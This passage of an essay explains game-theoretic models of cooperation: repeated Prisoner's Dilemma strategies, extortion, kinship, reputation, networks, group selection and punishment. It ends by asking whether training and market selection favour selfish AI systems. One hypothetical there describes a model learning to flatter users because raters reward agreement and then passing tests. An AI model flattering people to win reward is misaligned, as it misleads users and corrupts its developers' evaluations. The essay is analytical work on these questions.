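With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, w must be at least 1/2 to prevent invasion by players who always defect, and at least 2/3 to prevent invasion by players who alternate between defecting and cooperating.

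| w | Average rounds | Tit for tat | Always defecting | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

When cooperating costs one player c and gives the other a benefit b, both conditions become w ≥ c/b. For tit for tat to do strictly better than either rival, w must exceed c/b. If it costs 5 dollars to give someone 15, a chance of meeting again of more than one in three is enough, which means an average of more than one and a half rounds.

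These conditions assume that players never know which round is the last. If they know, they have no reason to cooperate in it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. But if both will defect in the last round, cooperating in the round before can't earn any future cooperation, so they should defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The programs that defected in rounds 199 and 200 of Axelrod's first tournament applied this reasoning only to the last two rounds, and a program that defected from round 198 would have beaten them. García and van Veelen (2018) note in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that very simple programs are an exception, because they may be unable to count far enough to recognise the last round.

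### Getting started among defectors

Tit for tat still has to become common in the first place. With w = 0.9, these are the expected totals when tit for tat players and defectors meet:

| | Meets tit for tat | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defects | 14 | 10 |

Repetition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which each strategy does better once it is common enough. If x is the share of tit for tat players, they do better than defectors when

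30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x)

This simplifies to 16x > 1 − x, or x > 1/17. So in a large population where players meet at random, tit for tat spreads once about 6% of players use it.

A single mutant among 999 defectors meets only defectors and gets 9 from each, while they get 10 from each other. It loses the point in the first round, when it cooperates and the defector doesn't. Longer games make this loss less important but don't remove it. With w = 0.99 the threshold falls to 1/197, but a lone mutant still does worse than the defectors around it.

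Axelrod and Hamilton's solution was that the first few reciprocators could live in a cluster, where they would meet each other more often than by chance. If reciprocators are so rare that defectors hardly ever meet them, they do better than defectors as long as more than one in 21 of their encounters is with another reciprocator. A family that stays together could be such a cluster. A small group also helps. In a group of ten, two tit for tat players average 11.3 each, while the defectors average 10.9.

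### What mistakes do to tit for tat

Suppose two tit for tat players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, while the first, copying the last move it saw, cooperates. They then keep taking turns to defect until another mistake happens, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. The next mistake can restore cooperation, but it can also leave both players defecting. Over a long enough game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare mistakes are. Each player then averages 2.25 a round, the same as if both chose every move by tossing a coin.

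Generous tit for tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. With the usual payoffs, it can forgive up to one defection in three without giving anyone a reason to exploit it. If it forgave more often, a partner could do better by alternating between defecting and cooperating. At that rate of forgiveness, an accidental defection leads to two rounds of retaliation on average. In the game where cooperating gives the other player a benefit b at a cost c, the limit is 1 − c/b. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives this rate as the standard definition of the strategy. If each player can give the other 15 dollars at a cost of 5, the strategy can forgive two defections in three.

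Win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the player's own last move, which the player repeats after getting 5 or 3 and changes after getting 1 or 0. When both players use it, an accidental defection gives the defector 5 and the victim 0, so the defector defects again and the victim switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so they return to cooperating two rounds after the mistake.

If players make a mistake in 1% of their moves, two tit for tat players cooperate only half the time in the long run. Two generous players cooperate 97% of the time, as do two win-stay, lose-shift players. Nowak and Sigmund let strategies of this kind mutate and compete in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), and win-stay, lose-shift did better than tit for tat. Mistakes also changed the rankings in Axelrod's second tournament when Knight and colleagues reran it with a 1% error rate.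 Borufsen's program, which can break out of alternating retaliation, came tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

Win-stay, lose-shift does better than generous players against someone who always cooperates. After one accidental defection it gets 5, so it keeps defecting, which stops unconditional cooperators from spreading. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a steady defector every other round. The defector then gets 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, which is the same as each of two cooperators gets. In the game with benefits and costs, Hilbe and colleagues find that win-stay, lose-shift is secure only if the benefit b is more than twice the cost c.

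### Why cooperation comes and goes

Even without mistakes, unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of tit for tat players, just as Doves can drift into a population of Retaliators. With w = 0.9, a defector scores 14 against a tit for tat player and 50 against an unconditional cooperator, while the other players score 30 against one another. Defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population.

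García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion and show that the opposite can also happen. In a population of defectors, a strategy that defects in the first round and then copies the other player always defects, so it can also spread by chance. With w = 0.9, once it makes up about 10% of the population, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies can invade. This second strategy loses a little against defectors but gets the copiers to cooperate. In García and van Veelen's simulations, which put no limit on how complicated a strategy could become, such invasions moved populations back and forth between cooperation and defection. They had proved earlier that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be indirectly invaded, so more sophisticated players wouldn't prevent these invasions.

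Cooperation still doesn't have to be absent much of the time. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated larger populations in which more individuals tried new strategies at random. With 1,000 players, strong selection and 0.5% to 5% of them experimenting each generation, the population cooperated nearly all the time. When fewer than 0.01% experimented, it spent more time defecting than cooperating.

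Experimentation helps cooperation in two ways. When everyone is defecting, it supplies the reciprocators that can form a first cluster. When most are cooperating, it maintains a variety of strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. This is presumably because a few defectors are always around to exploit leniency. In populations of 100, however, more experimentation made cooperative periods shorter. Earlier researchers mostly studied small populations with few mutations, which may be why cooperation looked fragile to them.

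### Is any strategy stable?

In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) had already cast doubt on whether reciprocity is stable. A pure strategy never chooses at random. Any such strategy has a counterpart that behaves identically when the two meet and differs only in situations that never arise between them. The two earn the same against each other, so which one does better can depend on how each fares against a third strategy.

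In a population of tit for tat players and a few who retaliate only after two defections in a row, everyone cooperates and earns 30 when w = 0.9. Suppose a few players join who defect in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move. Tit for tat and these newcomers take turns defecting, and tit for tat earns 23.7 against them. The more patient strategy ignores the first defection and earns 27, so it gains on tit for tat. However, a player who defects every other round never provokes the patient strategy and can earn 40.5 against it.

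The result assumes that players never make mistakes. If they sometimes do, every situation can arise, and strategies that would react differently no longer earn exactly the same payoff. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable. It has to be the best reply to itself after every possible history, including those that began with a mistake. A modified version of tit for tat meets this condition, and so does always defecting.

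The same problem appears in a more general form in the folk theorem. If players are likely enough to meet again, any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in a Nash equilibrium, as long as both players get at least what they would get from mutual defection. Some of these equilibria are very unfair. Suppose that one player always cooperates, the other defects in every third round, and both defect forever if either departs from the pattern. The first player averages 2 a round and the second 3.67. With w = 0.9, neither gains by departing from the pattern, because both would soon get only 1 a round. Repetition can therefore sustain exploitation as well as cooperation, and which of them a population reaches depends on its history.

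### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a way for one player to impose an unfair division without having to agree on a pattern. Their extortion strategies need to remember only the last round. They guarantee that, in a long game, whatever the player earns above the payoff for mutual defection is a fixed multiple of what the partner earns above it:

own payoff − P = χ × (partner's payoff − P)

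The extortioner chooses χ, which must be greater than 1, and the equation holds whatever the partner does.

This is easy to check in the game where giving 15 dollars costs the giver 5. If both players defect, neither gains anything, so P is 0. An extortioner with χ = 3 gives 60% of the time after the partner has given, and never after the partner has refused. If the partner always gives, the extortioner receives 15 dollars a round and pays 3 on average, for a gain of 12. The partner receives 9 on average and pays 5, for a gain of 4. If the partner gives half the time, the gains are 6 and 2. If the partner never gives, both get nothing. So the partner does best by giving every time, even though the extortioner then earns three times as much.

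A strategy that succeeds in a population spreads and then meets itself. This limits extortion, which had looked unbeatable against any opponent that adapts, including one that evolves. Two extortioners would each have to earn three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn nothing. Two tit for tat players earn 10 dollars each per round. Among unconditional cooperators, extortioners do well while they are rare, like Hawks among Doves, and the mixture settles at one-third extortioners when χ = 3. Tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift can both invade that mixture.

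Hilbe and colleagues simulated evolution among all strategies that remember only the previous round. Selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. In a group that small, a player can get ahead by making its neighbours worse off, and an extortioner never earns less than its partner. In larger populations, extortioners were never the most common type, but they sometimes helped cooperation get started. In a population of defectors, extortioners earn as much as the defectors do, so they can spread by chance, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them.

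Extortion does better when the two players come from separate populations, such as an animal and the microbes that live inside it, because extortioners then never meet each other. Extortioners also do better if their population evolves more slowly than the other. In one of Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, the microbes adapted quickly to their hosts and came to cooperate with extortionate ones, and the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the gains.

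Adami and Hintze reached a similar conclusion about single populations in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012). Extortioners evolved into less coercive players unless they could recognise each other and extort only outsiders. Stewart and Plotkin, in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), then studied generous strategies, which use the same mathematics in reverse. A generous player ensures that it bears most of any shortfall from full cooperation. If its partner gets 1 dollar less than the 10 each could have had, the generous player might get 3 less. Two generous players have no shortfall and get 10 each. These strategies did well in all but the smallest populations, and selection among all possible strategies favoured them disproportionately.

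### Judging motives instead of moves

All these strategies respond to what the other player did, with no regard for why. A tit for tat player can't tell a selfish defection from an accident or from justified retaliation. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player that tries to. Their Bayesian Reciprocator keeps an estimate of the probability that its partner is the same type of player as itself, and it values the partner's payoff in proportion:

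value of an action = own payoff + (probability that the partner is the same type) × partner's payoff

Suppose the player can give up 1 so that the partner gets 3. It does so if it thinks the probability that the partner is a reciprocator is above one-third. The probability starts at one-half, so the player gives at first. If the partner then refuses to give anything for no apparent reason, the probability falls and the player stops giving. If the partner refuses after being refused, the probability falls much less, because a reciprocator would have done the same. The player updates the probability using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking new evidence into account. It also has to estimate what the partner believes about it, since the partner might refuse out of greed or because it mistakes the player for a selfish one.

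Because the rule refers to payoffs instead of particular moves, it can handle new games. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested it in groups of ten, against selfish players and unconditional altruists, in a series of games that never repeated the same choices. When 2.5% of actions were mistakes, players using the rule became the most common type once each pair played at least three games. With nine games per pair, they outcompeted selfish players until nearly 30% of actions were mistakes. The same rule also supports cooperation through reputation, when players meet only once but can watch how others behave.

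In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this strategy competed with tit for tat, generous tit for tat, win-stay-lose-shift, extortioners and others, and it was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. It also sustained cooperation when games were too short, mistakes too frequent or benefits too small for the older strategies to do so. Some of this success comes from information that a real player would lack. The strategy knows how often mistakes happen, and its initial guesses cover exactly the types of player in the competition. A player whose motive wasn't among those guesses would be harder for it to judge.

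Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator" because it cares only about players it believes to be of its own type. Even an unconditional altruist doesn't qualify, so once it is sure it has met one, it stops giving and keeps whatever the altruist gives.

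## What else lets cooperators beat defectors?

Tit for tat does well because most of its help goes to players who return it. Cooperation can also survive among players who never meet twice, as long as something else directs help towards cooperators. In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue that this is the basic requirement behind all the rival theories of how altruism evolves. They call it assortment, meaning that cooperators meet other cooperators, or at least receive help, more often than defectors do.

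If helping costs c and gives the recipient b, the comparison is simple:

cooperators' lead = b × (cooperators' chance of receiving help − defectors' chance) − c

When strangers meet at random, cooperators and defectors have the same chance of receiving help, so cooperators end up behind by c, the cost of helping. Cooperators get ahead only if their chance of receiving help exceeds that of defectors by more than c/b, where b is the benefit to the recipient. If it costs 5 dollars to give someone 15, the difference must be more than one-third.

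Assortment explains cooperation only once we know what produces the assortment. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists five mechanisms and gives the condition under which each favors cooperation. The mechanisms are repeated meetings between the same two players, kinship, reputation, networks and group selection.

### Kinship

Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes animals help their relatives often helps copies of itself. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, such a gene spreads if

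b/c > 1/r

Here r is relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent, which is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. J. B. S. Haldane anticipated the rule when he said he would jump into a river to save "two brothers or eight cousins". If he were certain to drown, saving that many would only balance the loss of his own genes, so the rule would favor jumping only if he could also save a third brother or a ninth cousin.

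The rule follows from assortment. Suppose that each individual has a fraction r of its encounters with relatives who behave as it does, and the rest with random members of the population. Cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive help in the random encounters. Among relatives, cooperators always receive help and defectors never do. The difference is therefore r, and cooperators lead by rb − c. This lead doesn't depend on how common they are, so even a rare cooperator does better than the defectors. (In the supplement to his article, Nowak notes that the exact genetics of sexual reproduction are more complicated.)

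Kinship stops helping cooperators when relatives compete with each other. Suppose a bird helps its brother raise three more chicks, but the area is full and they crowd out three of another brother's chicks. The helper has spent effort and the family is no larger. Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013), in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, argue that competition affects defectors too. They find that costly altruism can evolve with hardly any kinship when competition sets defectors against each other.

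Cooperators could also do without kinship if they recognised each other by an arbitrary label, which biologists call a green beard. But a defector with a green beard would receive help without giving any.

### Reputation

People often help strangers who will never be able to repay them. Someone who helps one person can earn a reputation that leads others to help them later, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Nowak compares repeated exchange between two people to barter, and reputation to money.

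In the simplest model, cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and q is the probability of knowing the other's reputation. When nearly everyone cooperates, a cooperator always receives help, while a defector receives it only from those who don't know its reputation, with probability 1 − q. The difference is q, so cooperation is stable if

b/c > 1/q

But defection is stable as well, because a rare cooperator finds hardly anyone who will help it. Cooperators therefore spread only if they already exceed a threshold share of the population, which kinship doesn't require. In the 15-for-5 game, the threshold is half the population with q = 1/2 and about 6% with q = 0.9.

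The model oversimplifies reputation by treating everyone as either good or bad and assuming that all who know someone's reputation agree about it. In practice, an observer might see a cooperator refuse to help a defector and conclude that the cooperator is selfish. Nowak wrote in 2006 that nobody had exactly analyzed the realistic case, in which reputations come in degrees and people have different information about the same person.

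Reputation helps explain why human cooperation extends beyond the family. According to *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, most studies of who helps whom find that kinship matters, but people's cooperative networks are much wider than their families.

### Choosing partners

If players can leave a partner who defects, cooperators end up together without needing to know anyone's reputation. Suppose half of a large population cooperates, again in the game where giving a partner 15 dollars costs the giver 5. Players leave any partner who has just defected and pair up at random with someone else who is free. Pairs of cooperators stay together, except for one in ten that breaks up each round for other reasons.

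After a while, cooperators have a cooperative partner 76% of the time and defectors only 24%, because most cooperators are already paired with each other. A cooperator then averages 6.4 dollars a round and a defector 3.6. With random partners, a cooperator would average 2.5 dollars and a defector 7.5.

This works only if good partnerships last. In the example, cooperators can come out ahead if fewer than one pair in four breaks up each round. They also have to be common enough to find each other. If one pair in ten breaks up each round, cooperators do worse than defectors when they make up less than about 9% of the population.

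Moving away from defectors has similar limits. *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks* studies individuals who can move between two habitats and finds that cooperative safe havens form only once conditions pass a sharp threshold.

Partner choice can also make individuals compete to be generous. *Runaway Competition* describes a biological market in which helping more makes an individual more attractive as a partner. Nowak reports that if players can also refuse to play at all, some cooperation usually survives, but its level rises and falls.

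### Fixed neighbours

Cooperators can also benefit from each other's help if everyone simply stays put. In a network where each individual interacts with k neighbours, Nowak's condition is

b/c > k

The result holds in large populations where the game has only a small effect on fitness, and for a particular updating rule. Under this rule, a random individual dies at each step, and its neighbours compete to fill the place with their offspring, with chances proportional to their fitness. If the condition is met, a lone cooperator has a better chance of taking over the population than a newcomer whose strategy has no effect on fitness.

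A ring, where k = 2, shows where the condition comes from. Suppose a long row of cooperators borders a long row of defectors, and each cooperator pays 5 dollars to give 15 to each neighbour.

| Position | Receives | Pays | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator between two cooperators | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Cooperator at the border | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Defector at the border | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Defector between two defectors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

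If the cooperator at the border dies, a cooperator with a payoff of 20 and a defector with a payoff of 15 compete for its place. If the defector at the border dies, the competitors are a cooperator with 5 and a defector with 0. In both cases the cooperator's payoff is higher by b − 2c, so cooperators gain ground if b/c is more than 2.

The result depends heavily on the updating rule. Suppose instead that an individual first reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The outcome at the border now depends on which of the two individuals there reproduces more often. The defector does, because its payoff is 15 and the cooperator's is 5, and it got its 15 from that same cooperator. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* that under this rule no benefit is large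 enough for selection to favour cooperation in a single population. If individuals imitate their neighbours instead, selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds k + 2.

The effect of a network also depends on the game. The snowdrift game has the same order of payoffs as Hawk-Dove. Suppose getting home is worth 4 to each player and clearing the road costs 3, split equally if both players shovel. When players meet at random, the population settles with 40% cooperating. Hauert and Michael Doebeli put snowdrift players on lattices, where they interact only with their nearest neighbours. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert 2004) reports that the lattices tended to reduce cooperation, and that cooperators died out when the cost was high enough.

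Placing players on a lattice can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game, because the best reply is to do the opposite of one's neighbour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators survive in compact clusters, where their gains from each other outweigh their losses at the edge. In the snowdrift game, a cooperator does relatively well next to defectors, so clusters break up into thin branches that leave most cooperators exposed to defectors. This held on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, whether players updated all at once or one at a time. When each player could instead cooperate with some probability, the lattice increased cooperation if players updated one at a time and reduced it if they all updated together.

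### Competition between groups

Cooperators' share of every group can fall while their share of the whole population rises. For example, there might be two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and the other with two. Everyone has a baseline payoff of 1. Each cooperator gives up 1 to add 3 to a pool, which the group's ten members share equally.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
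| Each member's share of the pool | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Cooperator's payoff | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Defector's payoff | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Group's total payoff | 26 | 14 |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 74% | 9% |

Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in both groups, so the share of cooperators falls from 80% to 74% in the first group and from 20% to 9% in the second. But the first group, where most members cooperate, grows much more than the second. Cooperators earn 20.4 of the total payoff of 40, so their overall share rises from 50% to 51%.

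If the groups stay separate and keep growing in proportion to their payoffs, the gain soon disappears:

| Generation | First group cooperating | Second group cooperating | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 9% | 51% |
| 2 | 66% | 2% | 53% |
| 3 | 56% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 5 | 32% | 0% | 31% |
| 7 | 8% | 0% | 7% |

By the third generation, the first group contains 90% of all individuals. The second group is now so small that outgrowing it makes little difference, so the outcome depends on what happens inside the first group, where defectors reproduce faster than cooperators.

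Mixing everyone together and forming new groups helps only if cooperators mostly end up with cooperators again. In random groups, both types have equally cooperative companions on average, so all a cooperator gains by contributing is its share of the return on its own contribution. In a group of ten that share is 0.3, less than the 1 it contributed. In pairs it would be 1.5, so cooperation would spread even with random grouping.

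The other way to keep the gain going is for groups to replace each other. In the model behind Nowak's condition for group selection, there are m groups with at most n members each. Successful individuals reproduce more, and their offspring stay in the group. A group that is full occasionally splits in two, and a random group then dies out. Cooperation can evolve if

b/c > 1 + n/m

A single cooperator's descendants must first take over their own group, where they are at a disadvantage, and then that group must replace all the others. Larger groups make the first step harder, while having more groups gives cooperative groups more chances to benefit from their advantage. The benefit has to be twice the cost with ten groups of ten, 1.1 times the cost with a hundred groups of ten, and 11 times the cost with ten groups of a hundred.

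The formula assumes many groups that rarely split and a game that has only a small effect on fitness. For ten groups of ten, the more exact version in Nowak's supplement gives a threshold of 2.25 instead of 2. Migration makes cooperation harder because it lets defectors into cooperative groups. The threshold rises by 1 for each migrant that a group accepts, on average, during its lifetime. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2013) argues that biologists have exaggerated this problem by studying mainly pairs and simple public goods. In its model, altruists who help only under certain conditions can spread at realistic levels of migration.

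Cooney and colleagues calculate how strong competition between groups has to be for cooperation to survive when there are many large groups. Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff so that someone else gains 3, and groups with every proportion of cooperators are equally common at the start. Cooperation survives if selection between groups is more than half as strong as selection within them. If the two are equally strong, the average payoff settles at 1, halfway between universal defection (0) and universal cooperation (2). If selection between groups is five times as strong, it settles at 1.8. Competition between groups has to be stronger if fewer groups start out highly cooperative.

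This mechanism favours helping members of one's own group but not outsiders. Human behaviour is similar. Van Lange and Bergmann, in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, conclude from decades of research that people cooperate readily in pairs but that mistrust often prevents cooperation between groups.

### Is group selection different from kin selection?

Biologists have argued about group selection for decades. In *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, Cooper and Wallace (2001) complained that people had put much more effort into defending and attacking the idea than into modelling it.

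One side holds that kin selection covers every case, and that groups matter only because they bring together individuals with the same trait. In the two-group example, the average cooperator belongs to a group in which 68% cooperate, and the average defector to one in which 32% do. The difference of 0.36 can serve as r in Hamilton's rule. Multiplying it by the benefit of 3 gives 1.08, just above the cost of 1, so the rule correctly predicts that cooperators gain. Nowak's condition for group selection is also Hamilton's rule if r = m/(m + n).

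The other side considers selection between groups an equally valid explanation. Cooperators did worse than defectors in both groups, and their overall share rose only because one group outgrew the other. The 0.36 figure summarises the groups' composition, but it doesn't describe that process or show what would happen next.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as altruism. In a group of two, a cooperator that gives up 1 to add 3 to the pool gets 1.5 back, a net gain of 0.5. Its partner gains 1.5 without giving up anything. Some biologists call this altruism because the cooperator ends up worse off than its partner, while others say that an act which benefits the actor isn't altruistic.

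Fletcher and Doebeli think much of the argument is about two ways of adding up the same effects. They also argue that altruists needn't be related to those they help. Suppose two genes each make bacteria produce the same useful enzyme. If carriers of one gene live mostly among carriers of the other, both genes can spread, although neither helps copies of itself. Defenders of kin selection can answer that r needn't refer to family ties, and that modern versions of the theory allow for any correlation between an individual's genes and the behaviour of those around it.

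With r defined that broadly, the two approaches agree about when cooperators gain, and the remaining dispute is mostly about which description explains more. The choice still matters in practice because r depends on migration and group size, so predicting the effect of changing either one requires a model of the groups.

### Punishment and who pays for it

Players can also make defection unprofitable by punishing it. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, study a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Punishers cooperate, and then pay 1 to fine a partner who defected. With a fine of 3, the payoffs to the player on the left are:

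| | Meets a cooperator | Meets a defector | Meets a punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator who never punishes | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Defector | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Punisher | 1 | −2 | 1 |

A defector among punishers gets −1 while everyone else gets 1, so defectors can't invade. But cooperators who never punish do just as well as punishers when there are no defectors, and better when there are. They benefit from punishment without punishing anyone, which is called second-order free riding. They can drift into the population, as Doves drift into a population of Retaliators, and once they make up more than two-thirds of it, defectors can invade.

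For this reason Nowak says that punishment is "not a mechanism for the evolution of cooperation". In all the evolutionary models he knew of, something else, such as reputation or group selection, sustained the punishers. Sustaining punishers this way may be easier than sustaining cooperation directly, because punishers do as well as other cooperators when there are no defectors to punish.

The problem is worse when players reward cooperators. If a rewarder gives up 1 so that each cooperative partner gains 3, a cooperator who never rewards gets 4 from meeting a rewarder, while two rewarders who meet get only 3 each. Rewarders therefore do worse than cooperators who never reward, even when everyone cooperates.

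### When more cooperation lowers welfare

An institution can solve the free-rider problem by paying for punishments or rewards itself, but its spending has to count as a cost. Han and colleagues therefore measure social welfare, the population's total payoff minus everything spent on promoting cooperation.

They simulated populations of 50 and found that punishment by other players usually produced more cooperation than rewards did, but lower welfare. Larger fines at the same cost to the punisher usually lowered welfare further. Welfare falls because, with the payoffs above, a punisher and a defector get −3 between them, compared with 1 for an ordinary cooperator and a defector. A reward instead raises the total from 1 to 3. Part of the advantage of rewards therefore comes from the assumption that they create value, whether or not they change anyone's behaviour.

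The comparison between rewards and fines is fairer when the institution loses money on rewards. Welfare was highest with only about half the population cooperating when the institution had to spend 1 to deliver a reward of 0.7, and with about 80% cooperating when it could impose a fine of 3 for each unit it spent. Stronger incentives would have brought cooperation close to 100% in both cases, but the extra cooperation wasn't worth the expense.

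Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) study the same question mathematically in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*. They prove that if each unit spent gives a cooperator exactly one unit, one reward size maximises welfare, and larger rewards reduce it. This is surprising because such a reward only moves money from the institution to the player. Welfare probably falls because their total includes payoffs only while cooperators and defectors are both present. A large reward brings everyone to cooperate sooner, so less of the benefit is counted. Han and colleagues use long-run averages, which include periods when everyone cooperates, and find that welfare levels off instead of falling.

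The table lists the condition for each mechanism in its simplest model. The fine is what a defector loses when it meets a punisher.

| Mechanism | Condition | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting again | b/c > 1/w | A known last round, mistakes, too many unconditional cooperators |
| Kinship | b/c > 1/r | Competition between relatives |
| Reputation | b/c > 1/q, and enough cooperators to start with | Disagreement about reputations, justified refusals that look selfish |
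| Choosing partners | Difference in the chance of receiving help > c/b | Partnerships that don't last, too few cooperators to find |
| Fixed neighbours | b/c > k | Many neighbours, a different updating rule, Hawk-Dove payoffs |
| Competing groups | b/c > 1 + n/m | Migration, large or few groups, groups that never replace each other |
| Punishment | Share of punishers × fine > T − R | Cooperators who leave the punishing to others |

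## In what sense are AI systems under selection, and does it favour selfish ones?

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, each generation resembles the one before, and some variants leave more copies than others. These conditions don't require genes or living things, and AI development meets them in at least three places.

| Process | What varies | What carries over | What counts as fitness |
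|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning inside one model | The model's responses to a situation | Adjusted parameters, which make rewarded responses more likely | Reward |
| Copying the better models in a training run | Versions of the model with different parameters, settings or instructions | A copy of the model, which the developer may then alter | Score on the developer's tests |
| The market | Products from competing developers | Parameters, code, data and ideas, including those that rivals imitate | Users, revenue and computing power |

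The three kinds of selection can work against each other. Suppose a model learns to flatter people because human raters reward it for agreeing with them. The developer might drop that version because it does badly on an accuracy test. But if it passes and goes on sale, users might prefer it to a blunter rival.

### Learning as competition between behaviours

For some simple learning rules, the link to evolution is exact. Under a rule that the economist John Cross proposed in 1973, a learner keeps a probability for each action. After each round it raises the probability of the action it has just taken, in proportion to the reward, and scales the others down. If the action had probability x and earned a reward u between 0 and 1, then

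new x = x + αu(1 − x)

where α is the learning rate. Take the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and divide them by 5, so that they lie between 0 and 1. A learner with α = 0.1 cooperates 90% of the time, and so do the partners it meets.

- Nine times in ten it cooperates and earns 0.54 on average. Its probability of cooperating rises to 90.5%.
- One time in ten it defects and earns 0.92 on average. Its probability of cooperating falls to 81.7%.
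- The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is 89.7%.

Most rounds make the learner more likely to cooperate, but its probability of cooperating falls on average because each occasional defection changes that probability much more. In general, if the learner chooses an action with probability x, the average change in x is αx(f − f̄), where α is the learning rate, f is the action's average reward and f̄ is the learner's average reward over all its actions. Apart from the factor α, this is the replicator equation, with one learner's probabilities in place of a population's shares.

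Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that the learner's path approaches the equation's as the learning rate shrinks towards zero. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states the result for two learners playing each other, and *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes other learning rules that lead to the same equation.

Two learners that only meet each other behave like two separate populations, which can change the outcome. In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 10, a single population settles at 20% Hawks. Suppose one learner fights 21% of the time and the other 19%. The first faces an opponent that fights less than 20% of the time, so fighting has the higher payoff and it fights more. The second faces an opponent that fights more than 20% of the time, so it fights less. Eventually the first always fights and the second always yields.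 According to *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011), learners follow these two-population equations if they learn slowly and forget nothing, though their behaviour also varies randomly if they judge actions from only a few rounds.

Many learning algorithms also try actions that look worse, in case their payoff estimates are wrong. Under one common rule, Boltzmann exploration, the chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(estimated payoff ÷ temperature), so a higher temperature means more experimenting. *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning* (2009) shows that with this rule, the long-run outcome needn't be a Nash equilibrium. With the original Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and a temperature of 1, two such learners would each keep cooperating 23% of the time, although defecting always gives a higher payoff.

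Fast learners can end up even further from the theory. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, simulated groups of five in which a player who contributed gave up 1 and every member, including the contributor, received 0.9, so contributing always lowered a player's own payoff by 0.1. At the temperature they used, learners with accurate estimates would contribute about 45% of the time, but those with a high learning rate and little concern for future rewards contributed 85% of the time, probably because a learner updates its estimate only for the action it just took. When everyone contributes, contributing earns 3.5, and a low estimate for defecting can go uncorrected for a long time.

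Learners can also cycle through strategies, as populations do in Rock-Paper-Scissors. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that average reward may stay level while this happens, so training looks finished when it isn't.

Large neural networks differ from Cross's learner in more basic ways. His learner stores a separate probability for every action, whereas a network computes all its responses from the same parameters. Rewarding one response therefore changes others, including responses to situations that never came up in training. Even with only two actions, policy gradient, a standard training method, doesn't follow the replicator equation exactly. One action replaces the other at a speed proportional to the square of x(1 − x), rather than to x(1 − x), so rare behaviours take much longer to spread. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in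 stochastic games* (2026) points out that much of the theory covers only games in which an action earns a payoff but leaves the situation unchanged. A language-model agent that edits a file or sends an email changes the situation it faces next.

The theory is still a reasonable guide to which behaviours training will strengthen, but not to whether a model that has learned to defect in one game will defect elsewhere. It also gives no reason to expect selfishness in particular, since a model rewarded for giving way to others learns to give way.

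### Copying the better models

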